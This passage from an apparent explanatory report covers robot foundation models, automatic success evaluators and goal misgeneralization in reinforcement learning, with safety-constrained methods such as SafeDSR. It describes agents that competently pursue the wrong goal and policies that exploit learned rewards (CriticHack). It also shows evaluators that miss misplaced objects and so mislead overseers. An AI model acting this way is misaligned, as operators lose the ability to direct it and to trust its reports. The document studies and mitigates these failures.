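Parada's most specific claim about transfer is that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. This differs from the transfer in π0.7's shirt folding because the new body may be absent from the original training, but the model needs further training before it can use that body. The announcement gives no success rates for any of these tasks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini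 Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) states that the model is available only to selected testers. These claims therefore have much less evidence than those about π0.7, which also come from the developer but include measurements and comparisons.

### When the words contradict the habit

A robot can have a high success rate without following its instructions. Suppose 1,000 training recordings show a table with dirty dishes and rubbish, and in every one the robot puts the dishes in a tub and the rubbish in the bin. The picture alone determines the movements, so a network can predict them equally well with or without the instruction. Training therefore doesn't teach the network to use the instruction in this scene, and the robot will score well as long as people ask for the usual task.

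To test whether a robot model follows instructions, researchers can leave the scene alone and change the instruction. Ai and colleagues did this with two tasks that reversed patterns in their training data. In one, they told the robot to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. In the other, they told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though every recording of this task went from the fridge to the microwave. They note that models trained on such data often ignore the instruction and copy the familiar behaviour. π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did much better.

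Failure on a reversed task can have two causes. Suppose a robot fails 18 of 20 attempts to put dishes in the bin. If it put the dishes in the tub each time, as in the familiar task, the words had no effect. If it dropped them on the way to the bin, it followed the words but lacked the skill. A success rate doesn't distinguish the two, so testers should also count how often the robot carried out the familiar task. Only the first cause means the operator cannot direct the robot.

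The training data probably determine which scenes have this problem. Patel and colleagues' sweater experiment also changed the instruction while keeping the scene the same, and the policy instructed in words almost always made the right fold. All its training folds began from the same position, so it could not have predicted the movements without using the words. Engineers can deliberately make the words necessary by recording several tasks in each scene.

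Ai and colleagues also tested models on harder wording. They put several objects on a table and gave both plain instructions, such as "pick up the spoon", and indirect ones, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". All the models managed the plain instructions. π0.7 did better than its predecessors on the indirect ones, and adding subgoal images improved its results further.

The images were also critical for moving food from the microwave to the fridge. The image model had learned from web pictures and image editing, so it could draw food in a fridge even though no robot had recorded that task. The VLA then only had to find a movement that would turn the current view into the drawing. An operator could in principle check the drawing before the arm acts on it, but the system makes a new one at least every four seconds and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. (Other systems use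 video models to forecast whether an attempt will succeed.)

Another remedy leaves the VLA unchanged. The VLA generates several candidate movements, and a second model, the verifier, picks the one that best fits the instruction. This can make the robot perform worse if the verifier doesn't suit its policy. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automatic evaluators, mentions a study in which a mismatched verifier cut the simulated success of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, to under a fifth on instructions designed to cause trouble.

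### Automatic evaluators and wrong destinations

People cannot watch every attempt by a robot that does thousands of tasks, so developers increasingly use vision-language models to judge from recordings whether each attempt succeeded. Google DeepMind (2026) names this success detection as a speciality of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, an earlier version of its planning model. Developers can use the judgements to choose which recordings go into training, and to determine when the robot should stop and whether it moves on to the next step.

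Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks. Human annotators marked what happened in each attempt, and a program turned the marks into a score for how much of the task was complete at each moment. The score rises as the arm makes progress and falls when, for example, the arm drops the object or puts it in the wrong place. The evaluators had to identify whether the score rose or fell from one second to the next.

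The test included seven general-purpose models, among them GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one setup, the researchers gave each model two frames and asked whether the later one was closer to the goal. In the other, they gave it one frame per second from the whole video and asked for a completion score for each frame.

A model that raised alarms on a random quarter of all changes would catch a quarter of each kind of error. Liang and colleagues therefore compared the share of errors each model caught with how often it raised an alarm overall. The table shows the range across the seven models, and its last column covers both kinds of query.

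| Error | Cases | Caught, given the whole video | Caught beyond the overall alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object dropped, or release failed | 704 | 12–39% | 10–36 percentage points |
| Object put in the wrong place | 54 | 0–6% | at most 4 percentage points |

With pairs of frames, the models caught between 4% and 35% of the wrong destinations. The 35% overstates that model's usefulness, because no model's catch rate exceeded its overall alarm rate by more than 4 points. The model must therefore have raised an alarm on at least 31% of all changes, although the score fell in only about 10%. With a sample of only 54, the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern held for all seven models and both kinds of query.

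Evaluators trained specifically for robots did somewhat better. The best two flagged wrong destinations at a rate 19 percentage points above their overall alarm rate, but none caught more than half of them.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the errors look. A falling mug is visibly a setback, whatever the instruction was. But when an arm grasps a mug, carries it smoothly and sets it down on the wrong shelf, every frame looks like progress, and the evaluator has to compare the mug's final position with the instruction to recognise the error.

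Automatic evaluators often learn from successful recordings, in which progress increases with time. One common measure of their quality is how well their scores follow the order of the frames. A score based only on elapsed time, ignoring the video's content, would be perfect by this measure.

Judging a finished attempt is easier. Given several attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. On 34 failed attempts in which the robot broke a condition of the task or made the expected movements without effect, it gave only 6% a score typical of a completed attempt, while one of the specialised evaluators did so for 72%. A good general-purpose model is therefore useful for sorting recordings afterwards, but much less useful for stopping a robot that is about to put something in the wrong place.

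All of this assumes the camera shows the result, but over a third of the videos showed it only partly or not at all. In 22 of them, nothing relevant to the task was visible. When given pairs of frames, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the changes in these videos. The query allowed only two answers, progress or setback, with no option for unclear cases. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol three synchronised camera views made it noticeably better at detecting setbacks.

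Failing to notice an object put in the wrong place is worse for an overseer than missing a drop, partly because a drop tends to be easy to spot later. The mug is on the floor where anyone walking past can see it, and the next step usually fails. An object in the wrong place may go unnoticed until someone needs it, and if it was put in the rubbish bin, it may be gone. A planning model that misses the error will also continue with the rest of the task as if the step had succeeded.

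The evaluator tends to miss the typical failure of a VLA, which is to ignore the instruction. A robot told to "put the dishes in the bin" that puts them in the tub, as it always has, still works smoothly and drops nothing. The policy and the evaluator both follow what usually happens in such a scene rather than the instruction, so the evaluator is least likely to flag a failure when the operator can no longer direct the robot.

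The alarm log would then mislead the overseer about how often the robot makes each kind of error. Suppose a robot drops 100 objects and puts another 100 in the wrong place. At the best rates in the table, the evaluator would report 39 drops and 6 wrong destinations. Someone reading the log would conclude that the robot follows instructions well but grips poorly, and might work on improving its grip.

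Using such an evaluator as a reward could make the problem worse, because it would reward the robot for smoothly delivering objects to the wrong place. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment, *CriticHack*, in which training a policy against a fixed, learned reward could increase both its success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object. They recommend training evaluators on real failures labelled by cause. They also recommend separate checks for whether the object and destination match the instruction and whether the movement looks like progress.

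## Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

A robot can learn the wrong goal even when the evaluator rewarded it correctly in every training attempt. Suppose an arm is rewarded for putting a mug on the shelf with a marker, and the marker is always on the top shelf during training. If someone later moves the marker to the bottom shelf, the arm may still deliver the mug smoothly to the top one.

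In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns little reward when conditions change after training because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They contrast this with a capability generalization failure, in which the agent acts incompetently. For example, a robot arm might grope at empty air because the lighting has changed, making movements that don't serve any recognisable goal.

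To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path an agent takes:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) · η(R)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | d) · η(d)

The first line averages the probability that an agent pursuing a reward R would take this path, over possible rewards. The second does the same for simple devices d, which are fixed rules that turn an observation into a movement. The weights η are the prior probabilities of each reward or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

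Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that scripted paths across a 20 by 20 grid came from an agent. It was 99.99% for a path to the goal's old location and 6.7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. A path to the goal's new location also scored 99.99%, so only the low reward separates misgeneralization from success. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low". The calculation also becomes intractable in complex environments, so in their other experiments Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

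*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would make it do the task well. Neither definition requires the network to contain an explicit goal.

### A coin that was always at the end

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. During training, the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

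A success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes were probably coins that happened to be in its way. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward even when the coin was invisible.

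It is harder to identify the goal the agent did learn. Besides the policy, Langosco and colleagues' agents had a critic, a network that estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The critic's values peaked just before the wall, but the policy continued through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. Anyone inferring the goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

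When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more often, and increasing that share helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran three more experiments, in mazes.

| Experiment | Training | Test | Agent's behaviour |
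|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Line and gem | Yellow diagonal line anywhere | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The cheese experiment resembles CoinRun, but moderate variety in training helped less. When the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner, the agent still headed for the corner, even though this no longer worked every time. It relied less on the corner as the region grew, but the problem went away only when the region was quite large.

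In the experiment with the line and the gem, location gave no clue, so the agent had to choose between matching the colour and matching the shape. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way. This was a mistake only if the designer meant the line, since "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" describe the training task equally well.

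In the keys and chests task, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, and sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying.

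### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

Suppose the CoinRun experiment had given the agent its 10 points for reaching the end wall instead of the coin. In every training level, the agent would have received the same reward at the same moment. The action values and network updates would also have been the same, because training uses the reward only as a number. Further training on these levels therefore could not distinguish the two goals.

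The goal an agent learns therefore depends on which goal is easiest to learn with its network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour substitute goals that rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. For example, moving right is simpler than recognising a coin, and an agent finds keys more often than it opens chests.

Including a few levels that separate the goals may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for training that gets within ε of the highest possible average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels separates the goals, an agent that pursues the substitute goal everywhere averages at most α below the highest possible score. If α is no larger than ε, such an agent counts as successfully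 trained. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, always going to the corner lowers the average score by at most 0.01.

The share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one varied across three similar mazes. In two of them, one with cheese in a corner and one with keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe general rule.

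### Following a guide who goes the wrong way

The case closest to imitation involves an agent that learned to follow a guide. Shah and colleagues used an agent that DeepMind researchers had trained in a simulated 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. It received a reward for visiting the spheres in the correct order and a penalty for visiting the wrong one. The correct order changed randomly between episodes. The agent was not told the order, but its observations included the reward it had just received.

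During training, a scripted expert often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the correct order. The expert disappeared at random moments, so the agent had to remember the order. The agent received no reward for following the expert, though an extra training objective made the network predict the expert's position. The agent learned to follow the expert and then repeat the order by itself.

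Shah and colleagues tested the agent by replacing the expert with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran each pairing 100 times in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres, and the partner no longer disappeared. With the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert, according to the accompanying video page, *Goal Misgeneralization*. With the anti-expert, the agent kept following the anti-expert and its total reward became strongly negative, whereas acting randomly or doing nothing would usually earn 0 or 1.

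The agent could have noticed the problem, since it observed a penalty at each wrong sphere. But in training the expert always visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the expert meant doing the same. The agent probably had little reason to learn that it should stop following when it received a penalty.

Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map. This was incompetence, and it did much less harm because a stuck agent doesn't keep visiting wrong spheres.

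In the block-stacking experiments, the demonstration defined the task, and the arm was supposed to copy the layout. Here the guide only provided evidence about the task, and the reward determined whether the guide was right. A robot trained only with reliable guides cannot learn the difference.

### What a task input rules out

The agents in the CoinRun and maze experiments received no description of their task. A goal-conditioned arm receives its goal as an input, and it has to use that input to succeed if the training goals vary and the scene doesn't reveal them. This rules out some wrong goals, but not a wrong interpretation of the input that gave the right result every time in training.

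Suppose an arm stands behind a table 80 cm wide, and its base is always level with a point 50 cm from the table's left edge. The goal is a distance from the left edge, so a goal of 70 means that the mug should end up 70 cm from that edge. The arm could learn either of two rules:

- **Table rule.** Put the mug at the requested distance from the left edge of the table.
- **Base rule.** Subtract 50 from the goal and put the mug that many centimetres to the right of the base.

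Both rules give the same position for every goal as long as the table stays where it is. Hindsight relabelling doesn't help distinguish them, since every substitute goal comes from an attempt with the table in the same place. The base rule may well be easier to learn, because it doesn't require locating the edge of the table.

After training, someone pushes the table 15 cm to the left. The distances listed below are from the table's left edge to where the mug ends up.

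| Goal (cm) | Table rule (cm) | Base rule (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 65 |
| 70 | 70 | 85 |

With the base rule and a goal of 70 cm, the arm grasps the mug, carries it smoothly and lets go 5 cm past the edge of the table. Checking whether the arm responds to its input would not reveal the problem, because raising the goal by 20 cm still moves the mug by exactly 20 cm. Testers who ran the wrong-goal control would also miss the problem if they left the table in its usual place.

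An engineer could prevent this by moving the table in some training episodes. This would eliminate the base rule but not, for example, a rule that assumes the table is always the same height. Each change in the training conditions eliminates only the wrong rules that fail under that change.

A description in words can leave the same gap. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model from 2021, to give the value of an expression once it knew all the variables. The prompt included ten examples, each with exactly two unknown variables. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" All the examples were consistent with asking at least one question before answering, and this pattern outweighed the instruction. Current language models are far more capable, so the example is mainly an illustration. Robot models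 that ignore their instructions in familiar scenes show a similar problem.

The task input can be wrong if a program infers it from examples. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns reward weights for choosing flights from a customer's choices. The customer's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit her two past choices equally well, because she took the only non-stop flight each time. With those weights, the assistant looks for expensive night flights. A robot that uses successor features would have the same problem if it estimated its weights from too few examples.

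### Training on the situations that separate the goals

If engineers knew which situations separate the intended goal from a substitute, they could add more of them to the training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find such situations automatically. A second program, the adversary, selects levels in which the agent has high regret:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

An agent that goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps presenting levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to look for it. Selecting levels with low scores would not work as well, because it would also select impossible levels, from which the agent can learn nothing. Impossible levels have no regret, since the best possible score is also zero.

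If training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average score is provably within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels. In the experiments, the methods didn't always get that close. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of the underlying levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. With the most advanced adversary, which could also edit levels, the agent learned the right goal at every share tested, down to 0.001%, if the adversary was given the best possible score for each level.

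A program can calculate that score for simple tasks like mazes, but not for most robot tasks. When the same adversary had to estimate the score from the agent's best attempt so far, training with it worked less well than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent rarely got a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of its regret there was too low.

The method also assumes that training can include the situations that matter and that the reward is correct in them. For the arm, the adversary could discover the problem with the base rule only if the engineer had built a simulator in which the table can move.

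### Keeping several goals in mind

Another approach is to infer several goals that fit the training data and then find out which is right. Armstrong and colleagues gave a CoinRun agent the first 50 steps of 50 levels with the coin in a new position, without any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. The agent then trained further on the new levels using these rewards.

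| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the candidates | 71.70% |

The person only had to look at two pictures, one showing a high score under each candidate, and pick the one that matched the intended goal. In one level, the resulting agent went back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE is a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, whose staff helped write the paper, and the paper reports tests on only one game.

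With the arm, this approach would work well if the candidates included both the table rule and the base rule. For a goal of 70, the two rules differ by 15 cm as soon as the table moves, and that is a good time to ask the operator. Shah and colleagues discuss a general version, in which an agent keeps every interpretation that fits its training and defers to people when those interpretations conflict. They warn that such an agent may be too cautious if it acts only when all the interpretations agree.

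An agent can also ask for help without working out the alternatives. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Trinh and others in which agents detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action. Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign that an agent needs help. A new tablecloth may make the camera image more unfamiliar than moving the table 15 cm does, but only moving the table makes the base rule fail.

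*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when agents set their own intermediate targets, a separate estimator can reduce the problem by rejecting bad targets before the agents pursue them.

### Predicting the goal from the training

If engineers can't remove every wrong goal, they might still predict which one an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze. For 96 of them, training on one object was followed by the same amount of training on a second, which was sometimes identical to the first. They tested all the agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one each agent reached first.

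The choices were surprisingly consistent, given that training had not required the agents to rank objects they had never seen together. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Goals from the first training stage often persisted after the second, even when the two goals had no features in common. If they shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent pursued. Training a robot further on a new task may therefore leave its old goal in place.

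Shape usually mattered more than colour, which seems to contradict the result with the yellow gem. But individual shapes and colours differed in their influence, with crosses having the most and black the least. A general rule such as "agents go by colour" is therefore probably unreliable.

Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It represents the agent by a few numbers, such as how much it values each feature, and simulates how training would change them. They report that it predicts well, even for kinds of training they had not fitted it to. It is unclear whether the method would work for a robot, because someone would first have to list the features that might matter, which in the maze were just colours and shapes.

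If a policy is simple enough, a person can read its rule directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests. One case study uses a tree to detect goal misgeneralization in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner during training. A reader can check whether the tree refers to the goal's position, which isn't possible by looking at the weights of a large network.

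### Small games and ordinary failures

A sceptic could object that these are small games and researchers chose the training levels to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues largely accept this about their own work. They designed many of their examples deliberately, and say these examples reveal little about how often the problem occurs in practice.

The agent that followed the wrong guide is better evidence, because Google DeepMind (2022) says that nobody designed that behaviour, although the researchers had to introduce an anti-expert to reveal it. Shah and colleagues' other example of this kind, in which the language model InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting, may not be goal misgeneralization. As *more examples of goal misgeneralization* explains, that depends on whether the people who rated the model's answers would have preferred the advice to a polite refusal. If so, the feedback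 was at fault.

It is also fair to object that this is ordinary distribution shift, meaning that the agent fails because the test differs from the training. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both describe goal misgeneralization as a type of such failure. But the shift can be very slight. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting too many shields in a 200-step episode, after it had destroyed the monsters. Only the length of the episode had changed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

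The best reason to treat this failure separately is that the usual remedies can make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a model of what earns reward. Improving the model of the world probably makes the agent less clumsy, but if its model of the reward is biased, it will pursue the wrong goal more competently. In the table example, a clumsy arm with the base rule might miss its intended spot and accidentally leave the mug on the table, while a more precise arm would drop it over the edge every time.

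## Using learned predictions to limit and forecast behaviour

Some agents already learn to predict what will happen because they need these predictions to choose their actions. An overseer can use the same predictions to limit an agent's behaviour or to forecast it. For example, an operator who could see where a robot arm was going to put a mug could stop the arm before the mug went over the edge of the table.

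### A limit on the average cost

In the coffee robot example, the office manager set a penalty for each broken mug. The manager may find it easier to say how many breakages are acceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning makes that number part of the task:

maximise E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

subject to E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ] ≤ b

Here r is the reward at each step, c is a separate cost, such as 1 for each broken mug, and b is the limit. The usual approach still subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of cost, but a program sets λ after each episode:

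λ ← max( 0, λ + α × (episode cost − b) )

The penalty rises whenever the robot goes over the limit and falls when it stays under. The step size α controls how quickly.

The fast policy had totals of 0.9 for coffee and 0.3 for broken mugs, and the careful one had 0.6 and 0.05. Suppose the limit on the average for broken mugs is 0.1. The penalty then settles around 1.2, where the two policies have equal value, and the robot does best by using the fast policy on a fifth of its trips. Its average is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1, exactly at the limit. Because the limit applies only to the average, it doesn't stop the robot from hurrying on any particular trip.

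*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a limit of this kind to GPI. Its method estimates the right λ for a new task and uses it when choosing among stored policies. In simulation, it entered unsafe states less often than the comparison methods.

### SafeDSR

Most constrained methods assume that the cost never changes. If someone moves the shelf of mugs, the network that predicts future breakages has to relearn its predictions from whole trips. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, propose a method called SafeDSR that keeps the dynamics, the reward and the cost apart. One network learns features of each state and action, and another learns the successor features ψ for the current policy. The agent also learns a list of reward weights, w_r, and a list of cost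 weights, w_c. In each state, it picks the action with the highest

ψ(s, a) · w_r − λ × ψ(s, a) · w_c

The first term is the expected future reward, and ψ · w_c is the expected future cost. When the shelf moves, the agent can start by changing only w_c. The new w_c comes from regression on the costs of single steps, so an engineer could in principle label old recordings with the new costs instead of letting the robot break more mugs. BFM-Zero's penalties, by contrast, were fixed during training. Like other methods that use successor features, SafeDSR cannot limit a harm that its features don't capture.

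Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR on a simulated agent that had to cross one, two or three rooms to reach a goal. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 per step. Each step in a forbidden area counted as 1 towards a limit of 5 per episode. An episode ended after 1,000 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. They trained each method ten times, for 500,000 steps each time.

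They compared SafeDSR with 11 established methods and with SafeDQN, their own baseline, which trains a single network on the reward minus λ times the cost. That network has to relearn its values whenever λ changes. The table gives results for two rooms and includes two of the established methods, PPO-Lag and TRPO-PID. A safe arrival is an episode in which the agent reached the goal at a cost of no more than 5. The averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of the ten runs.

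| Method | Arrivals in training | Safe arrivals | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR | 3,491 | 2,138 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| SafeDQN | 1,213 | 98 | −4.9 | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 10,034 | 4 | 0.7 | 36.7 |
| TRPO-PID | 15 | 0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |

PPO-Lag reached the goal quickly by crossing the forbidden area. TRPO-PID incurred no cost, but only because it had stopped reaching the goal, which gives a return of −10 over 1,000 steps at −0.01 each. SafeDSR did much better than either, reaching the goal safely in a little over 60% of episodes by the end of training. The other episodes exceeded the cost limit or never reached the goal, even though the average cost was well below 5.

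In one room, SafeDSR was mediocre, with 3,792 safe arrivals compared with 8,164 for SafeDQN and 6,899 for TRPO-PID. In three rooms, it had 682 safe arrivals, while every other method averaged fewer than one. But its final cost there was 5.8, over the limit, and its return was −2.7. Averaged over all ten runs, the cost was 26, so at least one run must have had a cost above 60.

The comparison also favours SafeDSR somewhat. Girstl and colleagues tuned it for these experiments but used default settings for the established methods. They suspect many of those methods failed because they explored too little. SafeDSR and SafeDQN both took a random action a quarter of the time, so SafeDQN is the fairer comparison. Even so, SafeDSR seems to have had ten times as many network updates per training step, and SafeDQN improved a lot in two rooms when it trained for longer.

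### Moving the forbidden area

To test adaptation, Girstl and colleagues trained the agent with a diamond-shaped forbidden area and then changed the layout. One new layout had a square that left much less free space. The other swapped the allowed and forbidden areas, so the agent had to walk in the area it had learned to avoid. They first refitted only the reward and cost weights, then also adjusted λ, and finally trained the whole system for another 100,000 updates.

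After the first stage, the agent's paths had already shifted to fit the square. It also found an acceptable route through the swapped layout. Girstl and colleagues say that SafeDSR adapts within a few interactions with the environment. They present the results mainly as drawings of the agent's paths, because returns before and after a layout change are not comparable when the new layout can make the task easier or harder.

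In the later stages, training the whole system tended to help if the feature network had first been trained on random positions from all over the rooms, but could make the agent perform worse if it hadn't. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that has always avoided an area has no good features for it. A robot that has never driven on the wet part of a floor would have the same problem if asked to cross it.

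Refitting the weights makes the agent easier to direct before it makes the agent's penalty predictions accurate. The successor features still describe the old policy, so each prediction assumes that the agent will take one new action and then follow the old policy again. If the old route runs through the newly forbidden area, the predicted penalty for a detour may be much too high.

Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that the test environment was simple and that successor representations are hard to scale up. SafeDSR also needs a short list of possible actions to choose from, whereas a robot arm's movements are continuous. Girstl and colleagues leave the extension to continuous actions for future work.

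### One serious accident in twenty trips

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of the average cost can hide a serious risk. Suppose the coffee robot can take a shortcut between the desks or use the corridor. The shortcut causes no trouble on 19 trips out of 20, but on the other trip the robot spills hot coffee over someone, at a cost of 80. In the corridor, it always spills a little on the carpet, at a cost of 4.5. The shortcut's average cost is 4, so both routes meet a limit of 5 on the average cost.

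| Route | Reward | Usual cost | Cost on one trip in 20 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 80 | 4 |
| Corridor | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both routes meet the limit, so the robot takes the shortcut, which has the higher reward. Over 20 trips, the chance of at least one scalding is 64%, and over 100 trips it is more than 99%. Lowering the limit to 4.2 would be worse, because it would rule out the corridor but still allow the shortcut.

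A better remedy is to set a separate limit on scaldings. Constrained reinforcement learning allows several costs at once, so the manager could count each scalding as 1 and set a limit of 0.01 per trip. The shortcut, with a rate of 0.05 scaldings per trip, would no longer qualify. But the robot needs enough data to estimate how often scaldings happen. If it tries the shortcut ten times, there is a 60% chance that it will see no accident.

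Another approach is to make the agent averse to variable outcomes. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, replaced the expected return with

U = (1/β) × log E[ exp(β × return) ]

≈ average return + (β/2) × variance of the return

A negative β makes the agent avoid risk. The method stores the variances of the feature totals as well as their averages, so it can immediately calculate the approximate score for new reward weights, as with ordinary successor features.

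If the return is the reward minus the cost, the shortcut has an average return of 6 and a variance of 304, and the corridor has a constant return of 4.5. With β = −0.1, the shortcut's approximate score is 6 − 0.05 × 304 = −9.2, so the robot takes the corridor. The shortcut's exact score is about −40, so the choice is correct, but the approximation greatly understates how bad a rare, large loss is. It also penalises unusually good outcomes, because they increase the variance.

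Gimelfarb and colleagues tested the method on versions of the four rooms and the two-jointed arm from the original successor-feature experiments. In the rooms, they added traps that occasionally went off and ended the episode with a penalty. Over 128 tasks, the risk-averse agent earned less than one using ordinary successor features, but its failures gradually became rarer, while the other agent's became slightly more common. For the arm, they added random penalties in regions around some of the targets, mostly targets the arm had not trained on. The risk-averse arm had far fewer failures, generally because it hovered just outside the dangerous region, which would also be a failure if the task required touching the target.

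They also showed that if GPI compares policies by their average returns, the combined policy can take risks that a risk-averse agent would not, even when every policy in the library is cautious.

### What the agent expected to happen

Limits can use an agent's predictions without anyone having to read them, but people who want to know why a robot is turning left, or what it will do next, need predictions they can understand. Action values are not enough for this. If two routes to the desk are equally short and only one passes a glass, both have the same value, so people can't tell from the values which route the robot expects to take.

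Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, use a similar example to prove that nobody can always recover an agent's expected future from its action values after training. They therefore record it during training, in a "belief map" H, which resembles the successor representation but counts visits to each combination of state and action. Whenever the agent updates an action value, it makes the matching update to the map:

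H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × ( 1 for (s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a) )

Here a′ is the action with the highest value in the next state, s′, and the 1 counts the current visit. If the map H and the action values Q all start at zero, then throughout training Q(s, a) equals the sum of the entries of H(s, a), each multiplied by the reward for its state and action.

Consistency means that the map agrees with the agent's values, but those values may be wrong. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for putting down the coffee, after which the episode ends. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, the first update gives this action a value of 0.5, and the map gives it 0.5 visits. The two agree, but the true number of visits is 1.

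Seeing what a player has learned to expect, even when it is wrong, helps in finding faults. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack player properly and another on a small, fixed set of recorded games. The second player stopped taking cards too early, and the map of its expectations showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21. Simulating the game forward would have shown the real chance instead.

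In a game where a taxi fetches a passenger, the maps first showed several possible routes, which narrowed to one as the taxi approached its destination. Subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one showed how the expected futures differed. In one case, the two actions led to different but equally good routes.

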